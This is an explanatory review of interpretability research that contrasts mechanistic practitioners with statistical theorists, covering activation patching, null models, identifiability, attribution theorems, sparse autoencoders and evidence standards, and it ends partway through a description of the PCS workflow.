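# Standards of Evidence in Interpretability: Statistical Theorists and Mechanistic Practitioners

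## Basic concepts: features, circuits, interventions and statistical tests

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers design the training process that sets the weights, but nobody writes the rules the finished network follows. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind their networks' abilities.

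Two overlapping groups of researchers study interpretability. Mechanistic practitioners, many of them motivated by AI safety, reverse-engineer the parts of particular trained networks. Statistical theorists come from statistics, signal processing and theoretical machine learning. Each group has its own vocabulary, and readers need both to follow their exchanges.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the language models discussed here are transformers, the design behind current chatbots. Given some text, a transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a teaching tool for non-experts.

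The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Its activations at a given point are the numbers it computes there while processing an input. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

Each layer contains two kinds of part. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that a head working at the last word can fetch something from the third word (it can look back, never ahead). The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. Its individual units are neurons. Heads and MLPs all add their output to a running total at each position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this total, with some technical steps left out, as

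h_L = h_0 + (attention output + MLP output), summed over layers 1 to L,

where h_0 is the list of numbers the token started with. Because the total is a plain sum, a researcher can ask what one head contributed to it. After the last layer the model converts the total into one score per token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

### Features, circuits and tools for finding them

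A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, such as the text being in French. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, so researchers often look instead for a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many activation values that rises when the property is present. Barez and colleagues call such a structure a feature only if it is also causally relevant, so that pushing it up or down changes what the model does.

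Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold at most 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlaps cause little interference if few features are active at once. Superposition would explain why neurons respond to unrelated things, but such neurons can also arise without it, so it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

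A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Training rewards accuracy and penalizes using many items. Researchers then read the texts that activate an item most strongly and guess what it stands for. To build a probe, researchers first choose a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and then train a simple classifier to predict it from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it.

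A circuit is a small part of a network that, according to some researcher, carries out a particular task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example, much simpler than real circuits, that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component matters in this example.

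### Ablation and activation patching

Probes and SAEs only read activations. To learn whether the network uses something, researchers change it and watch the output.

Ablation removes or replaces part of a model's computation. The crudest version sets the output of a component, such as an attention head, to zero. Mean ablation instead substitutes the component's average output over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. A model might complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If ablating a head makes "Rome" less probable, the head mattered for the prediction, but it is hard to say what it contributed. The model's activations also carry the information that the sentence is in English and that it states a location, and ablation can damage any of this.

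Activation patching asks a narrower question. The researcher

1. runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations;
2. runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart;
3. checks whether the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris";
4. repeats this for other layers, positions or components.

In a worked case from Lincroft and colleagues, copying a single activation, at "Tower" in layer 20, from a run on an Eiffel Tower prompt into a run on a Colosseum prompt changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the shift points to a place where the model handles the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead find places where activity depends on the prompt's language.

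The usual measure is the logit difference, which *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) defines as the logit of the correct answer minus that of a competing one. In this example, it is the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris". A difference of zero means that the model assigns both answers the same probability, and each additional unit multiplies the odds of "Rome" over "Paris" by about 2.7.

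A patch can test whether an activation is necessary or sufficient for a behavior, depending on the direction of the patch. If putting a Louvre activation into the Colosseum run makes "Rome" fail, that suggests the original activation was necessary. If putting a Colosseum activation into the Louvre run makes "Rome" appear, that suggests the Colosseum activation was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that a component can pass one test and fail the other. If the output needs both of two components (an AND gate), breaking either one breaks the behavior, but restoring one alone does nothing. If either component will do (an OR gate), restoring one is enough, but breaking one does nothing because the other still works. Real models have such backup components, and in one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they compensated for about 70% of the effect that researchers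 had knocked out.

The replacement value also matters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared setting neurons to zero with resampling, which gives them values from other inputs, and the two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. A patch can only reveal what differs between the two prompts. Whatever part of the model determines that a place name should come next does the same thing for the Louvre and the Colosseum, so patching between these prompts cannot reveal it.

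Researchers test a whole circuit in a similar way, by replacing everything outside it and measuring how much of the behavior remains. Faithfulness is how closely a proposed circuit, or any other explanation, reproduces the behavior of the full network. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behavior. There are also formal hypothesis tests for circuits, which rest on the statistical ideas that follow.

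### Null hypotheses and multiple testing

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually the assumption that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers in many fields call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, the "5% level". A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that this kind of misinterpretation is widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

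Interpretability researchers have an unusual advantage here, because they can build the case in which the effect should be absent. Such a comparison case is a null model, and a common choice is the same network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the test. Apply the method to the trained network and to B random copies, count the number k of copies that score at least as well as the trained network, and compute

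p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The meaning of a significant result depends on the null model. One experiment from the same paper used probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did far better than random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives different words different activations, which a probe can exploit. Beating random guessing therefore shows that sentiment is readable from the activations, while the comparison with random networks tests whether training had anything to do with it.

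False positives accumulate when a researcher runs many tests. Suppose someone tests 10,000 neurons for a response to French text, each at the 5% level, and none of them actually responds to it. Each test has a 5% chance of detecting a response that isn't there, so about 500 neurons will pass. These false positives can look like a rich set of findings.

*Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* stresses that the error rate, here 5%, describes what to expect if every null hypothesis is true. The share of errors among the neurons that pass can be much higher. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 neurons do respond to French and the test catches all of them. The other 9,800 yield about 490 false positives, so about 71% of the 690 "discoveries" are wrong.

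The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 10,000 neurons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, but it misses weaker real effects. If each neuron gets its own p-value from the formula above, the random-copies test also needs at least 199,999 copies for any neuron to reach that threshold. A milder approach controls the false discovery rate, which *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data* defines as the expected proportion of false discoveries. The dead salmon comes from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put the fish in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. With no correction for multiple testing, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions.

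### Estimates and their uncertainty

Researchers often want to know how large an effect is. The estimand is the precisely defined quantity they want to estimate, such as the average drop in the logit difference, over all prompts of the Colosseum type, when a given head's output is set to zero. An estimator is a procedure for calculating an estimate of that quantity from data. It is biased if its estimates are too high or too low on average, and its variance measures how much they differ from one sample to another.

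Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's measured effect varies widely from input to input, and that small changes in the data or settings can then produce very different circuits.

A confidence interval puts a range around an estimate. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.8 on average over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 2 between prompts, the standard error of the average is 2/√100 = 0.2. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.4 to 1.2. With only 25 prompts, the standard error doubles and the interval runs from roughly 0 to 1.6, so the head may have almost no effect. The 95% means that if the experiment were repeated many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. The interval accounts only for random variation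 in which prompts are sampled. It doesn't account for a switch from zero ablation to mean ablation, which changes the estimand.

### Fit and uniqueness

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable when the available observations fit only one value of it. If an instrument reports only the sum of two numbers, and the sum is 10, the two numbers are not identifiable, because 3 and 7 fit the reading as well as 5 and 5. More data shrinks a confidence interval, but more readings of the sum would not resolve this ambiguity. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to interpretability, where an explanation of a network's behavior is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard of validity.

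*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives an input X, either 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X. The output is again an OR gate, so it is 1 if A or B is 1. The candidate explanations are the circuits containing A alone, B alone, both, or neither, and any node left out of a circuit is set to 0.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
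|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs (the first two columns), three candidates match the network perfectly. A researcher who tested only "A alone" would correctly report that the circuit is perfectly faithful on these inputs, but this would not show that the network relies on A rather than B. Preferring the smallest circuit does not settle the question, because A alone and B alone are the same size and play identical roles. Running more ordinary inputs would not help either, since X has no other values.

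The forced values in the last two columns distinguish the circuits. When X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the B-alone circuit, which omits A, predicts 0. Forcing B rules out the A-alone circuit in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. A good match between an explanation's predictions and the network's behavior shows that the explanation fits. To show that it is the only one that fits, researchers also need, for each rival, an observation that the rival predicts incorrectly, and the claim extends only to the rivals on the list.

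*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers often speak of "the" circuit for a task, which can lead them to overlook other equally valid circuits. It was obvious which interventions to try in the OR-gate network, but in a large model, where a backup pathway may be active only on certain inputs, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

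## How statisticians, signal-processing researchers and learning theorists came to interpretability

### From image classifiers to language models

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". It first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of posts that OpenAI researchers published in Distill, an online machine learning journal, from March 2020 to April 2021. The thread examined networks that classify images, and its opening article, "Zoom In", tried to explain neurons through the weights that connect them. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, reports that Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, then the dominant way of interpreting image classifiers. Saliency methods highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's output, and researchers had begun to distrust them. In 2018, for instance, Julius Adebayo and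 co-authors found that some of these methods produced much the same picture for a trained network and for the same network with random weights.

Several of the Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and in 2021 they turned from images to language. In the group's first long report on transformers, Nelson Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, comparing the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues published a study of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

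The people drawn to this work often came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. Many had accepted arguments that language models could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they shared most of their findings on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because the findings might speed up dangerous capabilities. The MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) fellowship program, which began in 2021, became a main way for newcomers to enter the field. Its scholars' papers include one on probes that detect hallucinations and one on networks that learn the operations of mathematical groups.

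These habits left few traces in academic databases. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science and found 960 works from 2024 under "interpretable machine learning", but only 23 under "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning". The database does not index blogs and forums, and many researchers who study the same topics never use the term, so the count of 23 is a poor measure of how much research was done.

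### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By 2024 researchers were using the word in at least four ways, which Saphra and Wiegreffe set out as follows:

1. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research identifies causal mechanisms inside a network that explain how it gets from input to output.
2. In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights.
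3. In the narrow cultural sense, it is any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
4. In the broad cultural sense, it is any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

A probe that predicts sentiment from BERT's activations counts as mechanistic interpretability under the broad technical definition, but not under the narrow one, which requires intervening on the network. Under the narrow cultural definition, it depends on who trained the probe. The boundary had become awkward by 2022, when Neel Nanda's popular guide to the field counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, even though ROME relies on activation patching.

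The cultural senses grew out of a split with researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who had been analyzing linguistic structure in neural networks since about 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018, and by 2020 the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had an interpretability track. These researchers already used probes, studied single neurons and attention heads, and argued about correlation and causation. They had also run into the problem of null models, since many badly designed probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

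When the Circuits researchers and their followers arrived in 2021, many did not know this literature. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that one much-discussed paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, and Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Nanda's guide credited activation patching to the 2022 ROME paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe document these complaints mostly from social media posts by NLP researchers, so their account covers the mechanistic researchers' response less well. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka briefly report that mechanistic researchers believed their detailed explanations offered deeper insight into model behavior. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

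### Feature attribution and an impossibility theorem

Statisticians came to interpretability through a long-standing concern with how to explain predictive models. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a survey written largely by researchers in statistics and biostatistics departments, places mechanistic interpretability within that older effort. One of its examples is Bin Yu's framework for checking whether a conclusion stays stable under reasonable changes to the data and the analysis.

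Much of interpretable machine learning concerns feature attribution, which scores each input variable by its contribution to a prediction. "Feature" here has its older meaning of an input variable, such as the applicant's income in a loan application, whether or not any network represents it internally. Two widely used methods are SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

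Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such scores can be no better than guessing for some of the questions people ask of them. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. A method is complete if the scores for an input x add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution μ:

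Φ_1 + Φ_2 + … + Φ_p = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ.

A feature attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each taken for the least favorable model that fits the description. The theorem says that for any test based on the scores,

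specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a test is guaranteed to catch 90% of cases in which the output falls, the best possible guarantee for cases in which the output rises is therefore that it clears 10% of them. Rejecting the null hypothesis at random 90% of the time, without looking at the model, would do equally well.

The result needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take values outside the range in question, and the baseline puts some weight on values there. Second, the class of possible models contains every function that behaves as specified inside the range and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models.

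A loan model with one feature, income, shows how the proof works. The baseline is zero income, and the applicant earns $50,000. In model A, the probability of approval rises from 0.2 at the baseline to 0.6 at $50,000 and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 0.2 to 0.7 at $40,000 and then declines, passing 0.6 at $50,000. Completeness requires the score for income to be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in both models, yet a raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behavior and any score, some model in the class has both, which is the same identifiability problem as in the OR-gate network.

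A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether trained networks resemble the counterexamples, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing when used to tell which way to change a feature or whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods, such as taking the gradient at the input, could do better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times with altered inputs. In the loan example, two queries slightly above and below $50,000 would answer the question.

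*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticizes this impossibility result and adds a different one. It shows that linear attribution fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and argues that this is more surprising than failure on complex functions. It proposes scoring groups of features together instead. The contrast is a little overdrawn, because the counterexamples in the earlier proof are also simple. Still, neither result rules out studying a network's internals. By 2024 mechanistic researchers were again using gradient-based attribution, which brought the dispute over saliency back into the field that Olah had named to distance it from that dispute.

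### Sparse coding and solvable transformers

Signal processing entered interpretability with the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Engineers and neuroscientists had spent decades on the problem it addresses, which is to approximate a measured signal x as Dz, where the dictionary D has more items than x has dimensions and most entries of z are zero. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to this literature, including Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1996 work on sparse coding, which began as an account of how the brain represents natural images.

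*Projecting Assumptions* (2025), on the relation between SAEs and the geometry of concepts, cites a classic algorithm that Ingrid Daubechies, Michel Defrise and Christine De Mol published in 2004. The algorithm starts from a guess for z and repeatedly improves it. In each round it computes how far Dz falls from x, adjusts z to shrink the error, pulls every entry of z towards zero and sets the smallest entries to exactly zero. An ordinary SAE makes its guess in a single pass through a trained layer, which is much faster but leaves open when one pass recovers the right items. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) connects the same body of theory to the superposition hypothesis. NLP researchers had been working separately on sparse word representations since at least 2018.

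Learning theorists came because language models did something that their theory had not anticipated. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Experiments on large models gave contradictory answers about how this works, so theorists looked for a version they could solve. Maleki and colleagues single out a framework that Shivam Garg and co-authors introduced in 2022. Each prompt is a small regression problem, a list of pairs (x_t, y_t) with

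y_t = β·x_t + noise,

and the transformer must predict the y that goes with a new x. The coefficients β change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples.

Statisticians have studied linear regression for two centuries and know what the best possible prediction looks like. That gave them something to compare a transformer with. Some went further and simplified the transformer itself to one layer of linear attention, which in essence predicts

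x_new · Θ · (x_1 y_1 + x_2 y_2 + … + x_T y_T).

The sum in brackets is a crude estimate of β, up to scale, which the model corrects using a matrix Θ that it learns in training. For inputs with p dimensions, Θ has about p² entries, so theorists let the number of training prompts grow in proportion to p², and the prompt length and the number of training tasks in proportion to p. They can then calculate the prediction error exactly in the limit of large p.

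But this transformer differs from real models in that it has no MLP and processes no language. Maleki and colleagues also note that many proofs in this area construct weights that could perform in-context learning without showing that ordinary training would find them. Mechanistic practitioners who start from a trained network know that training produced it, but they rarely have a known right answer to check their explanation against.

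### Causal inference

Activation patching is an experiment in the causal-inference sense, and some of its first uses on neural networks drew on that field. In 2020 Jesse Vig and co-authors studied gender bias in language models using causal mediation analysis, which separates the paths by which a cause produces its effect. Atticus Geiger and colleagues also applied patching that year. Geiger later helped develop causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated one.

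David Blei's group at Columbia University, known for probabilistic modeling and causal inference, entered interpretability research in 2024. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned informal expectations about circuits into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from the literature. One co-author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, worked at FAR AI, an AI safety research organization. Méloux and colleagues cite a version of the paper from the 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

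Victor Veitch's group at the University of Chicago worked on features. In a 2024 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Veitch, Kiho Park and Yo Joong Choe formalized the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. A sequel on hierarchies of concepts appeared at another conference, ICLR, in 2025. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

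### Singular learning theory

Safety researchers brought singular learning theory to interpretability themselves. The Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory and set it out in his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. Classical statistics assumes that different parameter values give different models, and that the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rises like a bowl in every direction from the best value. Neural networks break both assumptions. If a tiny network computes a·b·x, every pair of values whose product is 6 gives the same function, including a = 2, b = 3 and a = 3, b = 2. Watanabe called such models singular.

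The theory measures how much room there is around a good solution. Suppose a model has a single parameter w and its loss is w². The values with loss below 0.0001 stretch from −0.01 to 0.01. If the loss is w⁴, they stretch from −0.1 to 0.1, ten times as far. In general the volume of parameter settings with loss below a small ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ, and λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. For a Bayesian learner with n data points, the quantity that decides between solutions is approximately

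F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss per data point at the solution and lower F is better. Between two solutions that fit equally well, the learner favors the one with the smaller λ. In a classical model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, which yields the familiar penalty for extra parameters in the Bayesian information criterion. In a singular model it can be much smaller.

In 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden proposed on LessWrong a research program based on this theory, called developmental interpretability. Researchers would estimate λ near the network's current weights at many points during training. A sudden change would suggest that the network had reorganized, and researchers would then know where to look for a new circuit. By late 2026 Barez and colleagues counted developmental interpretability among six orientations in the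 field. Its foundations are firmer for Bayesian learners than for real networks, which learn by gradient descent. For a large network, researchers can only estimate λ by sampling.

### Shared money, meetings and authors

Safety funding reached academic statistics and machine learning before most of this work appeared. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a program on risks from advanced AI, was an important source. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records a round of $14,459,002 in April 2022, whose recipients included Blei, Veitch and David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University. Blei's grant was listed under truthful and honest AI and Veitch's under techniques for enhancing human feedback, so the round does not show that the foundation paid for their interpretability papers.

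Later grants were explicitly for interpretability. Bau received $562,128 in 2022, and Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* (2024) records another $1,095,017. *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work*, also from Open Philanthropy, records $737,000 for a group led by Geiger, to cover research, open course materials and a mentorship program. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1,000,000 for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard, who study whether language models form internal models of the user and of themselves. All four grants ran for two years.

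Tools have also moved in the other direction. Emma Pierson at the University of California, Berkeley, has used SAEs to find features of a text that predict an outcome, such as wording in restaurant reviews that is associated with a high star rating. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* (2025) records a three-year grant of $499,597 for Pierson to extend this approach to the behavior of advanced AI models.

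The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place at ICML in 2024. Its announcement on the Alignment Forum, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, called the event a "lagging indicator" of academic legitimacy and welcomed principled work on model internals even if it was not traditional for the field. A second workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025, drew over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's abstract for the third, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. The abstract also describes plans for a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches.

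That third workshop took place in July at ICML 2026 in Seoul. ICML (2026) received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and ran 44. The call for papers in the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* covered theoretical foundations as well as methods, tools and evaluations. The workshop publishes no formal proceedings, and it accepted both unpublished work and papers already accepted by the main conference. Readers can therefore infer little from acceptance alone about how much a result has been checked.

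With so much movement between fields, dividing researchers into statistical theorists and mechanistic practitioners leaves out a good deal. NLP researchers came from neither group, yet they were comparing probes with random baselines before most mechanistic practitioners had entered the field. Affiliations are also an unreliable guide. The paper by Shi and colleagues lists Blei under computer science, and the impossibility theorem, though framed in terms of specificity and sensitivity, came out of an internship at Google Brain. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by how their lead authors entered the field, which suits a history of communities but doesn't show what evidence a given paper contains.

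Individual researchers have also worked across the split. Saphra, who helped document it, co-wrote the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues with researchers from NLP groups, an Anthropic researcher and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) workshop invited submissions in 2026 on all aspects of interpretability and listed feature attribution as a topic.

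## What each group accepts as a demonstrated finding

Researchers can agree on what an experiment measured but disagree about whether it established anything. Mechanistic practitioners mostly want a detailed account of one part of one network, confirmed in several ways. Statisticians want an estimate that holds up on new data and under other reasonable analyses, while signal-processing researchers and learning theorists want a proof that states its conditions. Many people use more than one of these standards, and some of the field's strictest advice about p-values comes from mechanistic practitioners.

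### Close study of one network

In 2020 interpretability researchers had no agreed way to judge one another's results. Some, especially those trained in deep learning, wanted a benchmark for scoring interpretability methods, while others, from human-computer interaction, wanted user studies. Both approaches mainly measure whether a method is useful. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the field borrow from natural science instead. Researchers would study a network much as biologists study an organism, making factual claims about it and trying to prove them wrong.

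Their main example is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They called these neurons curve detectors, because each one appears to respond to curved edges at a particular angle. They gave seven arguments for this reading:

1. When a computer adjusts an image to activate one of the neurons as strongly as possible, the image fills with curves.
2. The photographs that activate the neurons most strongly contain curves at the expected angle.
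3. Artificial curves activate them too, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect.
4. As a photograph rotates, one neuron gradually stops responding and the next in the family starts.
5. The weights leading into the neurons amount to a method for assembling a curve from simpler curves and lines.
6. Later neurons that draw on them respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
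7. Weights that the researchers set by hand, following this account, behave much like the originals.

This list is valuable in large part because its arguments can fail for different reasons. Photographs of curves also contain wheels, fur and shadows, and the neurons might be responding to one of those. Artificial curves remove that possibility but cover only the shapes a researcher thought to draw. The weights help because a second cause of activation should leave a trace in them. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause, although they could not explain many of the smaller weights. They concluded that any other trigger must be rare or weak.

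Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, similarly argues in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) that several experiments of different kinds can be far better than many similar ones. To judge how different two experiments are, Nanda asks how well the result of the first predicts the result of the second. If they would always succeed or fail together, the second adds little.

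Practitioners also put great weight on causal intervention. Adjusting an image until a neuron responds is an intervention on the input, and it shows that curves activate the neuron but not that the neuron affects the network's answer. To show that, researchers have to change the neuron itself, by ablation or activation patching. A reader of Nanda's *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) asked whether work must include causal evidence to count as mechanistic. Nanda replied that using a model's internals is a separate matter from rigor, and called causal intervention "one powerful form of rigour".

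Successful prediction is a harder test. Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve practical goals such as controlling it. Nanda's team has since moved towards measurable tasks tied to safety problems, as Nanda described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

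Being able to control a model is weaker evidence of understanding it than it looks. In one of Nanda's exercises for beginners, the student averages a model's activations over 32 happy prompts, subtracts the average over 32 sad ones, and adds the difference back while the model is writing. This should make the text happier, but the student does not need to know how the model produces a mood. Successful predictions can also mislead. Before running the key experiments, Nanda once predicted which algorithm a small network would use to learn the operations of a mathematical group. The results fitted his prediction, but later researchers found that the network was using another algorithm from the same branch of mathematics.

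### When one example is enough

The claim that InceptionV1 contains curve detectors is only about that network, and the researchers have all of its weights. They are not estimating anything about other networks, so they don't need a sample of them, even though the study may look like a sample of one to a statistician. In his writing guide, Nanda calls this an existence-proof claim and holds that one example is enough if the result is trustworthy.

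The claim that image classifiers in general contain curve detectors, by contrast, needs a sample of networks. Olah and colleagues also suggested this, calling it universality. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), but described their evidence as anecdotal.

Even an existence claim needs some statistics. It covers one network but a great many images, so the researcher still has to choose test images fairly. How the researcher found the example also matters. In the earlier case of 10,000 neurons, none responds to French, but about 500 pass a test at the 5% level by luck. If the researcher retests those 500 on fresh text, about 25 will pass again, and a third round leaves about one. A neuron that responds strongly to French will keep passing. A researcher can therefore establish an existence claim even after a very large search,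 if they confirm it on data not used in the search.

The practitioners' standard has considerable merit because claims about a small part of a network can be checked far more thoroughly than claims about the whole. For a small enough circuit, they become questions of mathematics. Olah and colleagues accept that this approach has a narrower scope. They also point out that the discovery of cells changed biology even though it was a qualitative result.

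The same history shows where the standard tends to fail. Olah and colleagues modeled their bold style of claim on Theodor Schwann's cell theory of 1839. Schwann was right that living things consist of cells, but badly wrong that cells form much as crystals do. Practitioners can likewise be right about a striking example and wrong about how far it extends or how it arises. In *My Research Process* (2025), Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not skeptical enough. Often nobody tested a simple, boring explanation that fits the observations. To avoid cherry-picking, Nanda recommends choosing case studies at random, unless the claim is only that an example exists.

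### Predictability, computability and stability

Bin Yu, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the predictability, computability and stability (PCS) framework for all kinds of data analysis, partly because many published findings had failed to replicate. Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, cite reports that the biotech companies Amgen and Bayer could replicate only 11–25% of major discoveries in preclinical cancer research.

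Predictability serves as a reality check, usually a test of whether the analysis predicts data that the analyst held back. Computability means that people can carry out the analysis with the computing power they have. Stability means that the conclusion holds when the analyst changes the data or the method in ways that another competent person might have chosen. Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, turn these principles into a procedure. The analyst

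1. chooses a target quantity and lists the reasonable versions of the data and the reasonable methods;
2. discards any method whose prediction error exceeds a set threshold;
3. computes the target for every remaining combination of data and method;
4. reports the spread of the answers, for instance from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

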